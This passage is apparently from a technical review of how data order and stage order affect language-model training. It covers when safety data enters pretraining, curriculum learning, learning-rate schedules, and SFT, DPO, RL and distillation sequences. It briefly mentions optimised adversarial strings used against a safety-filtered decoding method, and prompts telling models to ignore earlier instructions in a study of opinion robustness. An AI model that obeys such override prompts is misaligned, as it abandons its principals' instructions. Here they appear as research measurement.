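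They also looked for the pattern in OLMo-2-7B, whose pretraining they could not control. They fine-tuned its SFT version on chemistry and measured which SFT examples it forgot. It forgot less on examples that the base model could already predict well. Among examples on which the SFT model did equally well, these familiar ones lost about a quarter as much performance as the unfamiliar ones. Familiar text may also be simpler or more common in style, so this result supports the account but does not establish that early exposure caused the difference.

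### Starting safety data at different points

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when models with 1.7 billion weights began training on safety data. The safety data started after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion pretraining tokens and continued to the end, while a fourth model never received any. Before the safety data started, the models trained only on text judged safe. The safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain their dangers, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In some runs, harmful passages also contained a special marker.

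With ordinary sampling, pretrained models were safest when safety data was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and least safe when it was never introduced. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the advantage shifted towards earlier starts. Starting at 20% was best, and starting at 0% also did well. The paper's summary recommends starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining, which fits the results before the mathematics fine-tuning better than those after it.

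The best time to introduce safety data also depended on how the models produced their answers. SafeBeam, a method that uses the special marker, generates ten continuations and discards the half that are, by the model's estimate, most likely to lead to the marker. It worked best on ordinary harmful requests when the safety data began at 0%, probably because those models had the most training in linking the marker with harmful text. But against attacks that optimise a string of characters to defeat each model, SafeBeam worked better when the safety data began at 20% or 60%.

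Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it, because the data always continued to the end of pretraining. The 0% model trained on the mixture containing safety data for 600 billion tokens, and the 60% model for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must also matter, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. That does not follow if there is a best amount, beyond which more safety data stops helping. Their error bars for ordinary sampling come from repeated sampling of answers, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if pretraining were repeated.

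### Do "early", "middle" and "last" conflict?

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in study design. In Sam and colleagues' comparison, every model given safety data was still receiving it when pretraining ended. Their result therefore concerns the best time to start, and doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text helps most when it comes last. A model could benefit from starting safety data 20% of the way through pretraining and still lose that benefit if the data stopped at 90%.

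In the main experiments by Feng and colleagues, the models were trained on the music data during pretraining and again in a dedicated stage just before chemistry. The early exposure changed how well the learning from the dedicated stage lasted, but did not replace that stage.

In the experiment with opposite orders, 500 million tokens of web text erased most of the protection from an equal amount of safety text, even though SFT later taught both branches the same refusals. This is in tension with the music result, in which early exposure to music data still helped after pretraining on billions of tokens of web text. The results differ possibly because the music data were mixed with the web text, whereas the safety text came in a single block that the next block could overwrite. The experiments also used different measures. Loss on music text changes gradually, but the result of a greedy refusal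 test can change abruptly once a model's preference passes 50%.

A direct comparison would require training one model family on the same number of safety tokens, placed in a block at the start, middle or end of pretraining, or spread evenly throughout. Each model would then get the same SFT, after which one copy would get DPO and another would get unrelated fine-tuning, with several seeds for each. If spreading the data worked better than an early block, repetition would matter more than when the model first saw the data. If the best arrangement depended on the final stage, no single arrangement would be best for robustness in general.

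## How the order of examples matters

The experiments on safety data moved whole blocks of text within pretraining, but developers can also reorder individual examples within a single training stage. They normally shuffle these examples. Curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues formalised in 2009, instead sorts them from easy to hard, on the theory that a network learns complicated patterns more easily after simple ones.

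Difficulty has no single definition, so researchers sort examples by a score. Some scores measure properties of the text alone, such as its length, readability, variety of vocabulary or how much a file-compression program can shrink it. Others use a trained model's loss on each example. Researchers also call it a curriculum when they sort by quality, with ordinary web text first and the best text last.

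### What a fair comparison needs

The run sorted from easy to hard and the shuffled run should use the same examples, because otherwise the experiment also tests which examples are better. A run sorted from hard to easy is also useful. Sorting in either direction puts similar examples next to each other, so only this reversed run can show whether going from easy to hard helps.

Each order also needs several seeds. If shuffling alone gives the final loss a standard deviation σ, and the true difference between two recipes is Δ, Sweeney calculates that a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

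15.7 (σ/Δ)²

runs of each recipe. For the two mixtures of mathematics and code described earlier, at a learning rate of 0.0001, that is about 65 runs of each. Most studies of curricula use between one and three.

The learning-rate schedule must also be the same for every order. Even then, the best order under one schedule may not be the best under another.

### Recency against a falling learning rate

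Consider a single weight, and suppose each example pulls it towards a target value. At step t, the weight moves a fraction η_t of the way to that example's target. After T steps, the example's share of the final weight is

η_t (1 − η_{t+1})(1 − η_{t+2}) … (1 − η_T)

An example's effect on the final model depends on the size of its own update and on how much of that update remains after later ones. Late examples have an advantage because few updates follow them, but their own updates are small if the learning rate is falling.

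Suppose training lasts 100 steps and ten of the 100 examples are especially good. The table shows the combined share of those ten examples under two schedules.

| Position of the best tenth | Constant rate of 0.1 | Rate falling evenly from 0.1 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 steps | under 0.01% | 1% |
| Steps 65–74 | 4% | 19% |
| Last 10 steps | 65% | 5% |
| Shuffled (average) | 10% | 10% |

At a constant learning rate, the best data should come last. With the falling rate, putting the best data last gives it half the influence it would have if shuffled, and the best place for it is about two thirds of the way through. However, a constant rate makes the final weight depend mostly on a few recent examples, so if the targets are noisy, the weight's variance is nearly four times as high as with the falling rate.

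*Straight to Zero* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models by measuring finished models' loss on their own training batches, in the original order. Models trained at a constant learning rate strongly overfitted the end of the data, whereas those whose learning rate fell linearly to zero had the lowest loss on batches slightly before the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) proposes placing high-quality data where this loss is lowest. Developers can predict that position from the training settings before training starts.

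### Saving the best data for last

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this conflict in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted by a quality score. At a constant learning rate, putting the best text last gave a clearly lower validation loss than shuffling, while the reverse order made the loss drift upwards. The advantage shrank as the learning rate decayed further or over a longer period, and eventually became negligible. The validation text was itself high-quality, so the gain at a constant rate probably came partly from the model having seen similar text most recently.

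The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate throughout training, and a warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it steady before lowering it near the end.

| Learning-rate schedule | Shuffled | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with checkpoint averaging | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Checkpoint averaging combines the weights of the last six checkpoints, which reduces noise without shrinking the late updates. The best result came from averaging checkpoints and lowering the learning rate moderately, to about a third of its peak. This beat shuffled data with a standard schedule by 1.64 points.

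These differences are small and have no error bars. Under the cosine schedule, sorting gave a higher benchmark average than shuffling but a worse validation loss, so which order is better depends on the measure. The trend in validation loss across many schedules is stronger evidence than any single pair of benchmark scores.

In the study, the best final learning rate was close to zero for shuffled data but about a third of the peak for sorted data. A comparison that uses only the standard schedule therefore favours shuffling. A fairer test would tune the schedule separately for each order, with equal effort, and also report results on a shared schedule.

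*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that changing the learning rate schedule can reverse which of two data orders works better. Its main model had 630 million weights and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this phase, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it for a block at the end. When the learning rate was constant, the final block gave the lower loss. The reversal appeared with three amounts of mathematics and in a second type of model.

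The best schedules kept the rate high after the mathematics arrived and lowered it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the decline started, the best decline took up 10% to 40% of the training time after the first mathematics data. "Best" here always means the lowest loss on the new data. Loss on web text generally rose as the mathematics became more concentrated at the end, so a developer who cares about both might choose a different schedule.

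A smaller comparison in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Raising the share of curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best score under a warmup-stable-decay schedule but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule.

### Sorting by difficulty

In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion weights on 10 billion tokens, sorted from easy to hard by one of six measures. These were compressibility, vocabulary variety, readability, length, the number of tokens per word, and how unpredictable the text was to a pretrained model. For every measure except readability, the sorted model was ahead of the shuffled one for roughly the first 4 billion tokens. The lead then narrowed, and most sorted models finished level with the shuffled one or slightly ahead.

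Two orders kept an advantage over shuffling throughout. The model trained on examples sorted by vocabulary variety reached the shuffled model's best score in 17.9% fewer steps, and its own best score was 1.8% higher. Sorting by length gave a similar best score to shuffling in 27.5% fewer steps. These figures come from one run per order, so they do not show how much a different shuffle would have changed the result.

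Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so a falling rate cannot explain why the lead of the models trained on sorted data narrowed. A simpler explanation is that these models learned the easy material sooner, and the model trained on shuffled data caught up once it had seen the same data. The examples that come last may matter too. The model trained on data sorted by unpredictability got worse late in training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy text among the hardest examples.

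Some of their other experiments also changed how much hard and easy text the model saw. With "quadratic pacing", about a quarter of the tokens came from the hardest tenth of the text and less than 1% from the easiest tenth. Its gains over shuffling could therefore come from the extra hard text rather than the order.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) describes much longer training runs on identical examples. Elgaar and Amiri sorted 300 billion tokens by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. They trained models with 14 to 410 million weights on these three orders and a shuffled one, and a model with 1 billion weights on the verb order and the shuffled one.

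The orders gave similar results up to 60 billion tokens. After that, loss began to rise in the smaller models trained on shuffled examples. In shuffled models of up to 160 million weights, the output layer also came to rely on a few dominant directions, a sign that a small model has run out of capacity. The models trained on sorted examples avoided this late change. The differences had largely disappeared at 410 million weights, and Elgaar and Amiri do not claim that sorting has a lasting advantage at 1 billion.

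They also reversed the verb order in a small model. This removed much of the accuracy advantage, so direction mattered. But the reversed model's output layer still ended in a much better state than the shuffled model's, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from grouping similar text, regardless of the direction of the order.

Sorting also changed when the models saw each kind of source. For example, the frequency order put more computer code early and more general web pages late. The experiment therefore shows that order had an effect, but not that difficulty caused it. The effects also varied by skill. On average across model sizes, the verb order raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 points, while the frequency order lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" by about 14 points.

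To see whether order changed the course of learning, Elgaar and Amiri used measurements of the weights to fit a statistical model that divided training into five phases. The phases were the same for every order, but the time spent in each differed. Fitting one model to all the orders together made shared phases easier to find than separate fits would have.

### Position within fine-tuning

The order of examples in the first epoch can affect the result of supervised fine-tuning even when the data is repeated for several epochs, as it usually is. Ju, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Training Imbalance in LLM Fine-Tuning via Selective Parameter Merging*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for three epochs on school mathematics or general instructions, with a new order in each epoch. Examples that came early in the first epoch still had a higher loss at the end of training than those that came later.

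Recency cannot explain this, since an example's position in the first epoch did not determine its position in the last. During the first updates, the model may mostly learn features that all the examples share, such as the answer format, and retain less about each particular example. The loss was measured on the training examples, so a higher loss does not necessarily mean that the model handles similar new questions worse.

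To remedy this, they fine-tuned several copies of the model, each on a different order of the examples, and merged them. They took each weight from a randomly chosen copy, and chose again if fine-tuning had left that weight unchanged. The merged model's loss on the training examples no longer clearly depended on their position. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 41.3% to 45.3%. The average gain over five tests was 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 points from averaging the copies.

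Merging might help even if an example's position did no harm, because combining several runs cancels other random differences between them. Ju and colleagues kept the same examples together in each batch, changed only the order of the batches, and got nearly the same gains, so the gains don't come mainly from changing which examples share a batch. A more direct control would be to merge runs that use the same data order but differ in other random choices. The method also multiplies the compute needed for fine-tuning by the number of copies trained.

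Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, looked for a better order within a single run. They scored each example's difficulty by the model's loss on it and by how common its tokens are in web text. The model trained on the examples from easy to hard in the first epoch and in shuffled order in the second. The table gives average scores on six mathematics and coding tests. In the first three columns, only the first epoch differed.

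| Model | Shuffled | Hard to easy | Easy to hard | Easy to hard, no shuffled phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.5 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 48.5 | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 52.1 | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 62.7 | 62.1 | 64.3 | 56.2 |

The common final phase of shuffled training controls for recency in the first three columns, as in Mutlu's experiment. Without that phase, two of the four models scored far below the ordinary baseline, perhaps because they had just trained on a long run of unusually hard examples.

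The gains of 1.6 to 4.3 points are less certain than they look in the table. Hu and colleagues averaged two evaluations of each model, which does not measure how much the scores would change if they trained it again. In two pairs of tests, one test also reuses the other's coding problems with stricter checks, so the six scores are not independent. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on mathematics and found no order that was best overall. Whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy worked better depended on the model and the task.

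### Order effects that did not repeat

A much larger study shows how easily the apparent benefit of an order can turn out to be noise. For *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues carried out 761 fine-tuning runs on models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They taught pairs of mathematical skills, such as algebra and combinatorics, in separate blocks or mixed together. This tests the order of blocks rather than of individual examples, but the statistical problem is the same.

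The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B, six pairs of skills, three seeds and equal amounts of data for each skill. The largest order effect was 6.2 percentage points in the summed accuracy on both skills, more than three times the standard error estimated from seeds. Two repeats of the whole experiment gave differences of 1.0 and 1.5 points, in opposite directions. Results evidently varied more across full repeats than across seeds, and picking the largest of six effects made a chance result more likely.

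Matching the amounts of data also mattered. When Chen and colleagues used all 962 algebra examples and 622 calculus examples, reversing the order also changed the length of the final block, and the orders ranked the opposite way from how they had with equal amounts.

Order may still have an effect despite the null result, because with three seeds the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 5.4 points or more. That is larger than any gain from easy-to-hard training in Hu and colleagues' table. The experiment did detect a 4.8-point benefit over both skills from mixing them. About three quarters of that benefit came from not forgetting the skill that block training had taught first.

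Order also had a clear effect when the training examples conflicted. Chen and colleagues wrote the answers to half of a problem set as numerals and the answers to the other half as words. Training on the halves in sequence instead of mixing them changed the share of correct answers in the second format by 27 percentage points, but barely changed how many problems the model solved.

Chan (2026), in *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence*, found no clear effect of example order in a small pretraining experiment. Chan mainly wanted to test an ancient Chinese sequence of symbols as a training order, but the controls included easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and shuffled data. Each model had 11.5 million weights and trained for five minutes. On an Apple computer with a standard schedule, these three orders finished within 0.02 bits per byte of one another, well below the 0.06 of noise that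 Chan estimated from three seeds. No order was clearly better with a constant learning rate either.

On an Nvidia graphics card, shuffling the data had appeared to beat keeping its original order by 0.11. Chan attributes most of this gap to software that optimises the program for the hardware. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the first experiments on the two machines also measured difficulty differently.

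### Endpoint or speed?

The best evidence that order changes the final model comes from pretraining runs that introduce valuable data late, in models with 0.6 to 1.5 billion weights. Whether the late placement helps or hurts depends on the learning rate when the model trains on those data. Much of the effect can be explained by how strongly each example influences the final model, without assuming that easy examples prepare it for hard ones.

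Sorting by difficulty more often changes the speed of learning than the final result. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, it gave an early lead that mostly shrank by the end of training. Models with up to 160 million weights did finish in a different state after 300 billion tokens, but larger ones showed little difference. If the schedule ends with a falling learning rate, an early lead also saves less compute than it seems to, because stopping early would mean rerunning or moving that final decline.

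In fine-tuning, an example's position in the training order changed how well a 7-billion-weight model fitted it. The gains from training on easy examples before hard ones, reported for models with 1 to 8 billion weights, may also be real. Until someone repeats them with enough training seeds, shuffling is the safer default, and any proposed order should have to beat several different shuffles.

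## How the order of post-training stages matters

Swapping two post-training stages can change the training examples, not just their order, because in RL and on-policy distillation the model generates the answers it trains on. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model assigns a probability to each token in the student model's answer, and training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did. SFT and DPO normally use answers collected in advance, so an earlier stage affects how the model responds to those answers but not their content.

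### What RL can learn from a model that nearly always fails

The one-logit model used earlier to study reversal shows how much this can matter. Let p = σ(z) now be the probability of a correct answer. As before, SFT on the correct answer raises z at the rate 1 − p. RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer raises it at the rate p(1 − p). The extra factor of p appears because the model must produce a correct answer before the reward can reinforce it. With RL, getting from z₀ to z₁ takes

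(e^(z₁) + 2z₁ − e^(−z₁)) − (e^(z₀) + 2z₀ − e^(−z₀))

units of training. Suppose z starts at −7, so that the model is right 0.09% of the time. SFT for 5.1 units raises this to 12%, and RL for 11.3 units then raises it to 50%. If the same amount of RL comes first, it achieves almost nothing, and the SFT that follows leaves the model at 12%. RL alone would need about 1,110 units to reach 50%.

GRPO has a similar problem in practice. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. With eight answers per group and a success rate of 0.09%, more than 99% of groups would contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal.

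*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that RL could fail to improve three small language models on artificial tasks that combine several simple operations. Some checkpoints could carry out every operation reliably but did not improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions, RL produced large gains. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), every attempt to train a Llama 3.2 base model on an arithmetic card game with RL alone failed because the model followed instructions so poorly that the researchers could not extract answers to reward.

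### Reinforcement learning before or after distillation

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* used Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and Qwen3-14B as the teacher. The RL stages rewarded answers that a program verified as correct. The student initially averaged 18.9% across six mathematics tests and one science test, while the teacher averaged 42.1%.

Distillation alone raised the student's accuracy to a peak of 33.6%, but it fell to 29.2% by step 200. Adding a short SFT stage on the teacher's correct answers first raised the peak to 35.4% and prevented most of the decline. Starting with RL instead gave the student a much higher accuracy before distillation, 38.5%, but distillation from the same teacher then cut it to 28.4%, close to the result without RL.

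The student's accuracy fell while its output probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. Distillation rewards matching the teacher rather than answering correctly, and a small model may imitate a larger model's approach without being able to carry it out.

The benefits of RL did survive when the researchers applied it to the teacher. RL raised the teacher's accuracy from 42.1% to about 57%, and students of the improved teachers peaked at 38.5% to 43.7%. As a control, the researchers trained the teacher to imitate its own correct solutions. This didn't improve the teacher much, and its students peaked at 33.4% to 34.9%. An earlier stage can therefore affect distillation through the teacher as well as the student. However, this comparison changes which model receives RL, so it doesn't test order alone.

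RL also worked well after distillation. The researchers took several checkpoints from distillation and several from SFT, all with similar accuracy, and trained each with the same 260 steps of RL. The distilled models finished at 38.5% to 43.1% accuracy and the SFT models at 33.4% to 36.8%, although the SFT models had started slightly ahead on average. The SFT models stopped improving by step 100, while the distilled ones were still improving at the end.

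Here too, models with equal scores responded differently to the same training. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, does not appear to explain the difference. A model with higher entropy tries more varied answers, which could help RL, but the two groups' entropies overlapped, and some SFT models started with higher entropy than distilled models and still scored lower after RL. The researchers suggest that distillation helps because the teacher corrects the kind of answers that the student will later produce in RL, but they did not test this directly. The ranges above also describe different checkpoints rather than repeated seeds.

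Together, the experiments come close to swapping two stages. RL followed by distillation ended at 28.4%, while distillation followed by RL reached at least 38.5%. The swap is inexact because the first stage always used one mathematics dataset and the second stage another, so each method's dataset changed with its position. Still, the gap of at least ten points is much larger than most effects of example order.

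### Does the last stage determine a model's opinions?

A final distillation stage erased nearly all the benefit of RL, but some methods override earlier training less completely. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tested this with five training sequences, such as SFT–DPO–RL and SFT–RL–DPO, using GRPO for RL. The training data were survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. The researchers varied the share of training answers that matched each group.

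In one experiment, they used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings, from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then followed each route, keeping the original mixture of opinions until the last stage and changing it there. (For the SFT-only route, the last stage was a second round of SFT.)

The second round of SFT almost completely replaced the original leaning. All 11 models became neutral when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. But after DPO on a balanced mixture, the models stayed close to their original leanings, and the most partisan ones became neutral only when opposing opinions made up a clear majority of the mixture. When the route included RL, some models did not become neutral under any mixture. The SFT–DPO–RL route preserved the original leaning most strongly.

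The loss functions explain much of this. Take a question with two answers, and suppose a share q of the training examples favours answer A. SFT reaches its lowest loss when the model gives A with probability q, whatever it did before. DPO's reference copy is normally the model as it was when the stage began, and its loss is lowest when

βΔ = ln(q / (1 − q))

where Δ is the change in the log-odds of A since the stage began. If the data are balanced, the right-hand side is zero, so DPO has no reason to change the preference. With β = 0.1, a model that favours A by 50 to 1 would need about 60% of the examples to favour the other answer before it became neutral. GRPO can get stuck for a different reason. If a model always gives the same answer, all its samples earn the same reward, and there is no difference to learn from.

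In another experiment, the researchers trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each, using balanced data for every stage except the last. The models generally exaggerated the imbalance in the last stage's data. The exaggeration was weakest after SFT–DPO–RL and stronger after SFT–RL–DPO, which the researchers took as evidence that the order of DPO and RL matters.

That comparison changes two things, because the unbalanced data was used in RL on one route and in DPO on the other. Comparing SFT–RL with SFT–DPO–RL avoids this problem, since both routes used the unbalanced data in RL. The added DPO stage reduced the exaggeration, perhaps because it made the models more confident and their sampled answers less varied. It also gave them more training, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of order.

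The first stage had lasting effects even when later stages changed the opinions a model expressed. The researchers tried to shift models towards the opposing group's answers, either by prompting them to ignore earlier instructions and give those answers or by fine-tuning them on those answers. The table shows how often models that finished with a Democratic leaning switched to the Republican answer.

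| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt, two stages | Prompt, three stages | Fine-tuning, two stages | Fine-tuning, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 54% | 29% | 41% |
| Democratic | 14% | 11% | 26% | 28% |
| Republican | 2% | 6% | 37% | 83% |

Models that had started out Republican were the hardest to sway with a prompt but the easiest to fine-tune back. The second result looks like savings (faster relearning), since fine-tuning was restoring an opinion the model had learned before. Resistance to prompts is therefore a poor guide to resistance to further training. The evidence comes from one model and one political topic, and "Democratic leaning" covered any agreement score above 0.6, so the models being compared may have finished with leanings of different strength.

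A model's training history also affected what it passed on to other models. The researchers chose teachers with agreement scores within 0.1 of one another and fine-tuned smaller models on the teachers' answers to ordinary questions, such as school mathematics. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' opinions. The effect was largest with teachers from the SFT–RL route and smallest with those from the SFT–DPO route.

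### How much SFT should come before RL

Developers often choose the SFT checkpoint with the highest score for RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using seven mathematics benchmarks. Mistral-NeMo-12B's pre-RL score kept rising over four epochs of SFT on the same data, but its post-RL score stopped improving after two. SFT substantially raised Qwen3-4B's pre-RL score but lowered its post-RL score. Training on the shortest example solutions improved scores faster during SFT than training on randomly chosen ones, but produced a worse model after RL.

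A higher SFT score still usually predicted a better final result. Across runs with different numbers of examples and epochs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for Llama3-8B and 0.78 for Mistral. The correlations with the final result were higher for loss on solutions held out from SFT (0.94 and 0.90) and for Pass@64 (0.95 and 0.92).

Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. A model that solves every problem 40% of the time has a lower average accuracy than one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest (40% against 50%). But the first model's Pass@64 is nearly 100%, so RL can find correct answers to reinforce on every problem, while with the second model it finds none on half of them.

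The reported final scores are the best from at least four RL runs and several checkpoints per run, so they overstate what a single run would achieve. This selection seems unlikely to explain such strong correlations, though.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) found a similar pattern in a model that learned to navigate simulated app screens. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, with SFT for one to five epochs before RL. The model with one epoch of SFT began RL with a lower reward but learned faster and finished with the highest reward. They concluded that a moderate amount of SFT is best. However, they tried no fewer than one epoch, so the best amount could be smaller, and they compared reward during training rather than success on new tasks.

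Too much SFT could harm RL even if RL found the best possible solution. RL often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the SFT model. The model that best balances the reward r against this penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_SFT(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π_SFT(y) is the probability under the SFT model. Suppose the correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.2. RL can then multiply the odds of the correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. If SFT left that answer with a probability of 10%, RL can raise it to 94%. If SFT left it with 0.01%, RL can raise it only to 1.5%. *GIFT* (2026) makes this argument about SFT models that have become too narrow, and proposes a form of SFT that keeps more of the base model's variety.

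In an analytical model, by contrast, more SFT always helped. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studied a single-layer network that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each decision separately, though some corrections are wrong. RL gives a reward only if every decision is right, so SFT shortens its slow start by making rewards more frequent. With 12 decisions, a network that is right half the time on each one earns a reward once in 4,096 attempts, while one that is right 80% of the time earns a reward about once in 15.

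Longer SFT also lowered the error at which RL levelled off, with diminishing returns. This result assumes that the overall size of the weights stays fixed and that the learning rate is always set to improve accuracy as fast as possible. Patel and colleagues then trained OLMo-2-1B on school mathematics with three seeds, and SFT again removed the slow start. That experiment supports the claim about speed, but not the claim that longer SFT lowers the final error.

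The findings are compatible because "more SFT" meant different things. In the analytical model, every example is new, so the network can't memorise a fixed dataset. It also makes only one decision per input, so there is no variety of answers for SFT to reduce. In the interface experiment and the comparisons of epochs, more SFT meant repeating the same data. When *Quagmires* instead used more examples, Mistral's scores rose both before and after RL.

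The starting model matters too. A model that rarely produces a correct answer needs SFT before RL can work, while one that already produces many has less to gain from SFT and may lose useful alternatives. SFT before distillation showed a similar pattern in the Qwen3 experiments described above. Final accuracy rose from 30.9% with 25 steps of SFT to about 35% with 75 to 150 steps, then stopped improving. It levelled off close to the point where the loss on held-out examples first stopped falling, which would give developers an easy way to tell when to stop SFT.

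### Do SFT and RL always undo each other?

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, argue that whichever stage comes second must degrade what the first achieved. They offer a proof for each order, but both proofs depend on strong assumptions.

For SFT followed by RL, they assume that SFT and RL use the same kinds of prompts, that SFT has matched its data exactly, and that RL then reaches the best balance between reward and penalty given by the formula above. They prove that the SFT loss cannot fall during RL and rises by

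C = average over prompts of [ ln Z − (average reward of the SFT answers)/β ]

where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the SFT model's answers. C is zero if all the SFT model's answers to a given prompt earn the same reward, and positive otherwise.

The result is weak evidence about RL in particular. If a model already has the lowest possible loss on some data, any stage that changes its answers to the prompts in that data must raise the loss. A higher SFT loss is also not necessarily harmful. Suppose the SFT data contain two answers equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. RL raises the probability of the better answer from 50% to 73%, which raises the SFT loss from 0.69 to 0.81 because the model no longer matches the even split in the data.

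For RL followed by SFT, Niu and colleagues assume that RL has reached a maximum of the reward, and that any move away from it lowers the reward in proportion to the KL divergence from the RL model. SFT must then lower the reward if it changes the model at all. But this assumption is already most of the conclusion, and it often fails. If two answers are equally good, SFT can shift probability from one to the other without lowering the reward. RL may also have stopped short of the maximum, because of the KL penalty or limited training, in which case SFT on correct answers could raise the reward.

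Researchers tested both orders of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on Qwen3-0.6B, which had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss rose above that of the original model. When SFT followed RL, accuracy dropped sharply and ended at 67.2%, compared with about 69.5% for the original model. This last result is strange because the SFT used correct labels, and the researchers report no repeated seeds, so something particular to this set-up may be responsible. The experiment shows that each stage can disturb the other, but not which order gives the better final model, because the researchers measured loss in one order and reward in the other.

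### Four skills learned in one order

In longer sequences, gains and losses can depend on several earlier stages. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, web search, customer service for online shops, and instruction following, in that order. The search and shop stages began with SFT to teach the model how to use tools, then switched to RL. The other two used RL alone. The table shows the model's score on one test of each skill after each stage.

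| After training on | Mathematics | Search | Online shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Online shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Training on mathematics improved the model's search performance before it had any search training, and learning to search then did little harm to its mathematics. The shop stage then erased nearly all the gains in both. SFT moved the weights three to seven times as far as RL did, but this cannot fully explain the forgetting, because the search stage also began with SFT and caused little of it.

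Search performance more than doubled during the last stage, although that stage taught only instruction following. Most of this gain may have come from better instruction following, rather than from the recovery of a skill that the shop stage had suppressed but not erased. When Wang and colleagues trained the base model on instructions alone, its search score rose by 13 points, from 13.3 to 26.4, compared with a gain of 19 points in the full sequence. Earlier training had a clearer effect on the mathematics score. Training on instructions alone cut it from 6.5 to zero, whereas the same kind of training in the full sequence raised it from 6.0 to 10.2.

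The sequential model's main problem was losing skills it had already learned. Earlier training did not make it much worse at learning new ones. Just after the corresponding stages, it scored 45.2 on search, 34.0 on the shop test and 84.8 on instructions, compared with 49.9, 33.2 and 86.2 for models trained on one skill alone.

Wang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by further training the final model with on-policy distillation, using the checkpoint from each earlier stage as the teacher for the skill trained in that stage. The mathematics score rose to 21.3 and the search score to 45.2, while the shop score fell slightly to 27.7 and instruction following barely changed. Distillation had lowered accuracy in the RL-trained Qwen3-4B student, but here each teacher was an earlier version of the same model that still had the skill the student had lost.

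Wang and colleagues trained the four skills in only one order, so their results measure forgetting and transfer rather than order dependence. They chose that order to resemble pipelines in which each stage builds on earlier ones. Moving the shop stage to the start might preserve more of the mathematics and search skills, or the shop skill might degrade instead.

### Orders that have hardly been tested

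SFT, DPO and RL can be run in six orders. The study of political opinions tested only the two that begin with SFT, because the models first had to learn to answer with an option number, which DPO, RL and the evaluation all required. The experiments with Qwen3-4B included RL before distillation, but not every order with DPO. Niu and colleagues tried RL before SFT, but only in a very small model.

Nobody has shown that putting SFT first gives the best final model. Whether a model needs SFT first to produce answers worth grading in RL depends on the base model. As Niu and colleagues point out, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model with RL alone, and it became good at reasoning. For its later model R1, DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL twice, so a pipeline can use each method more than once.

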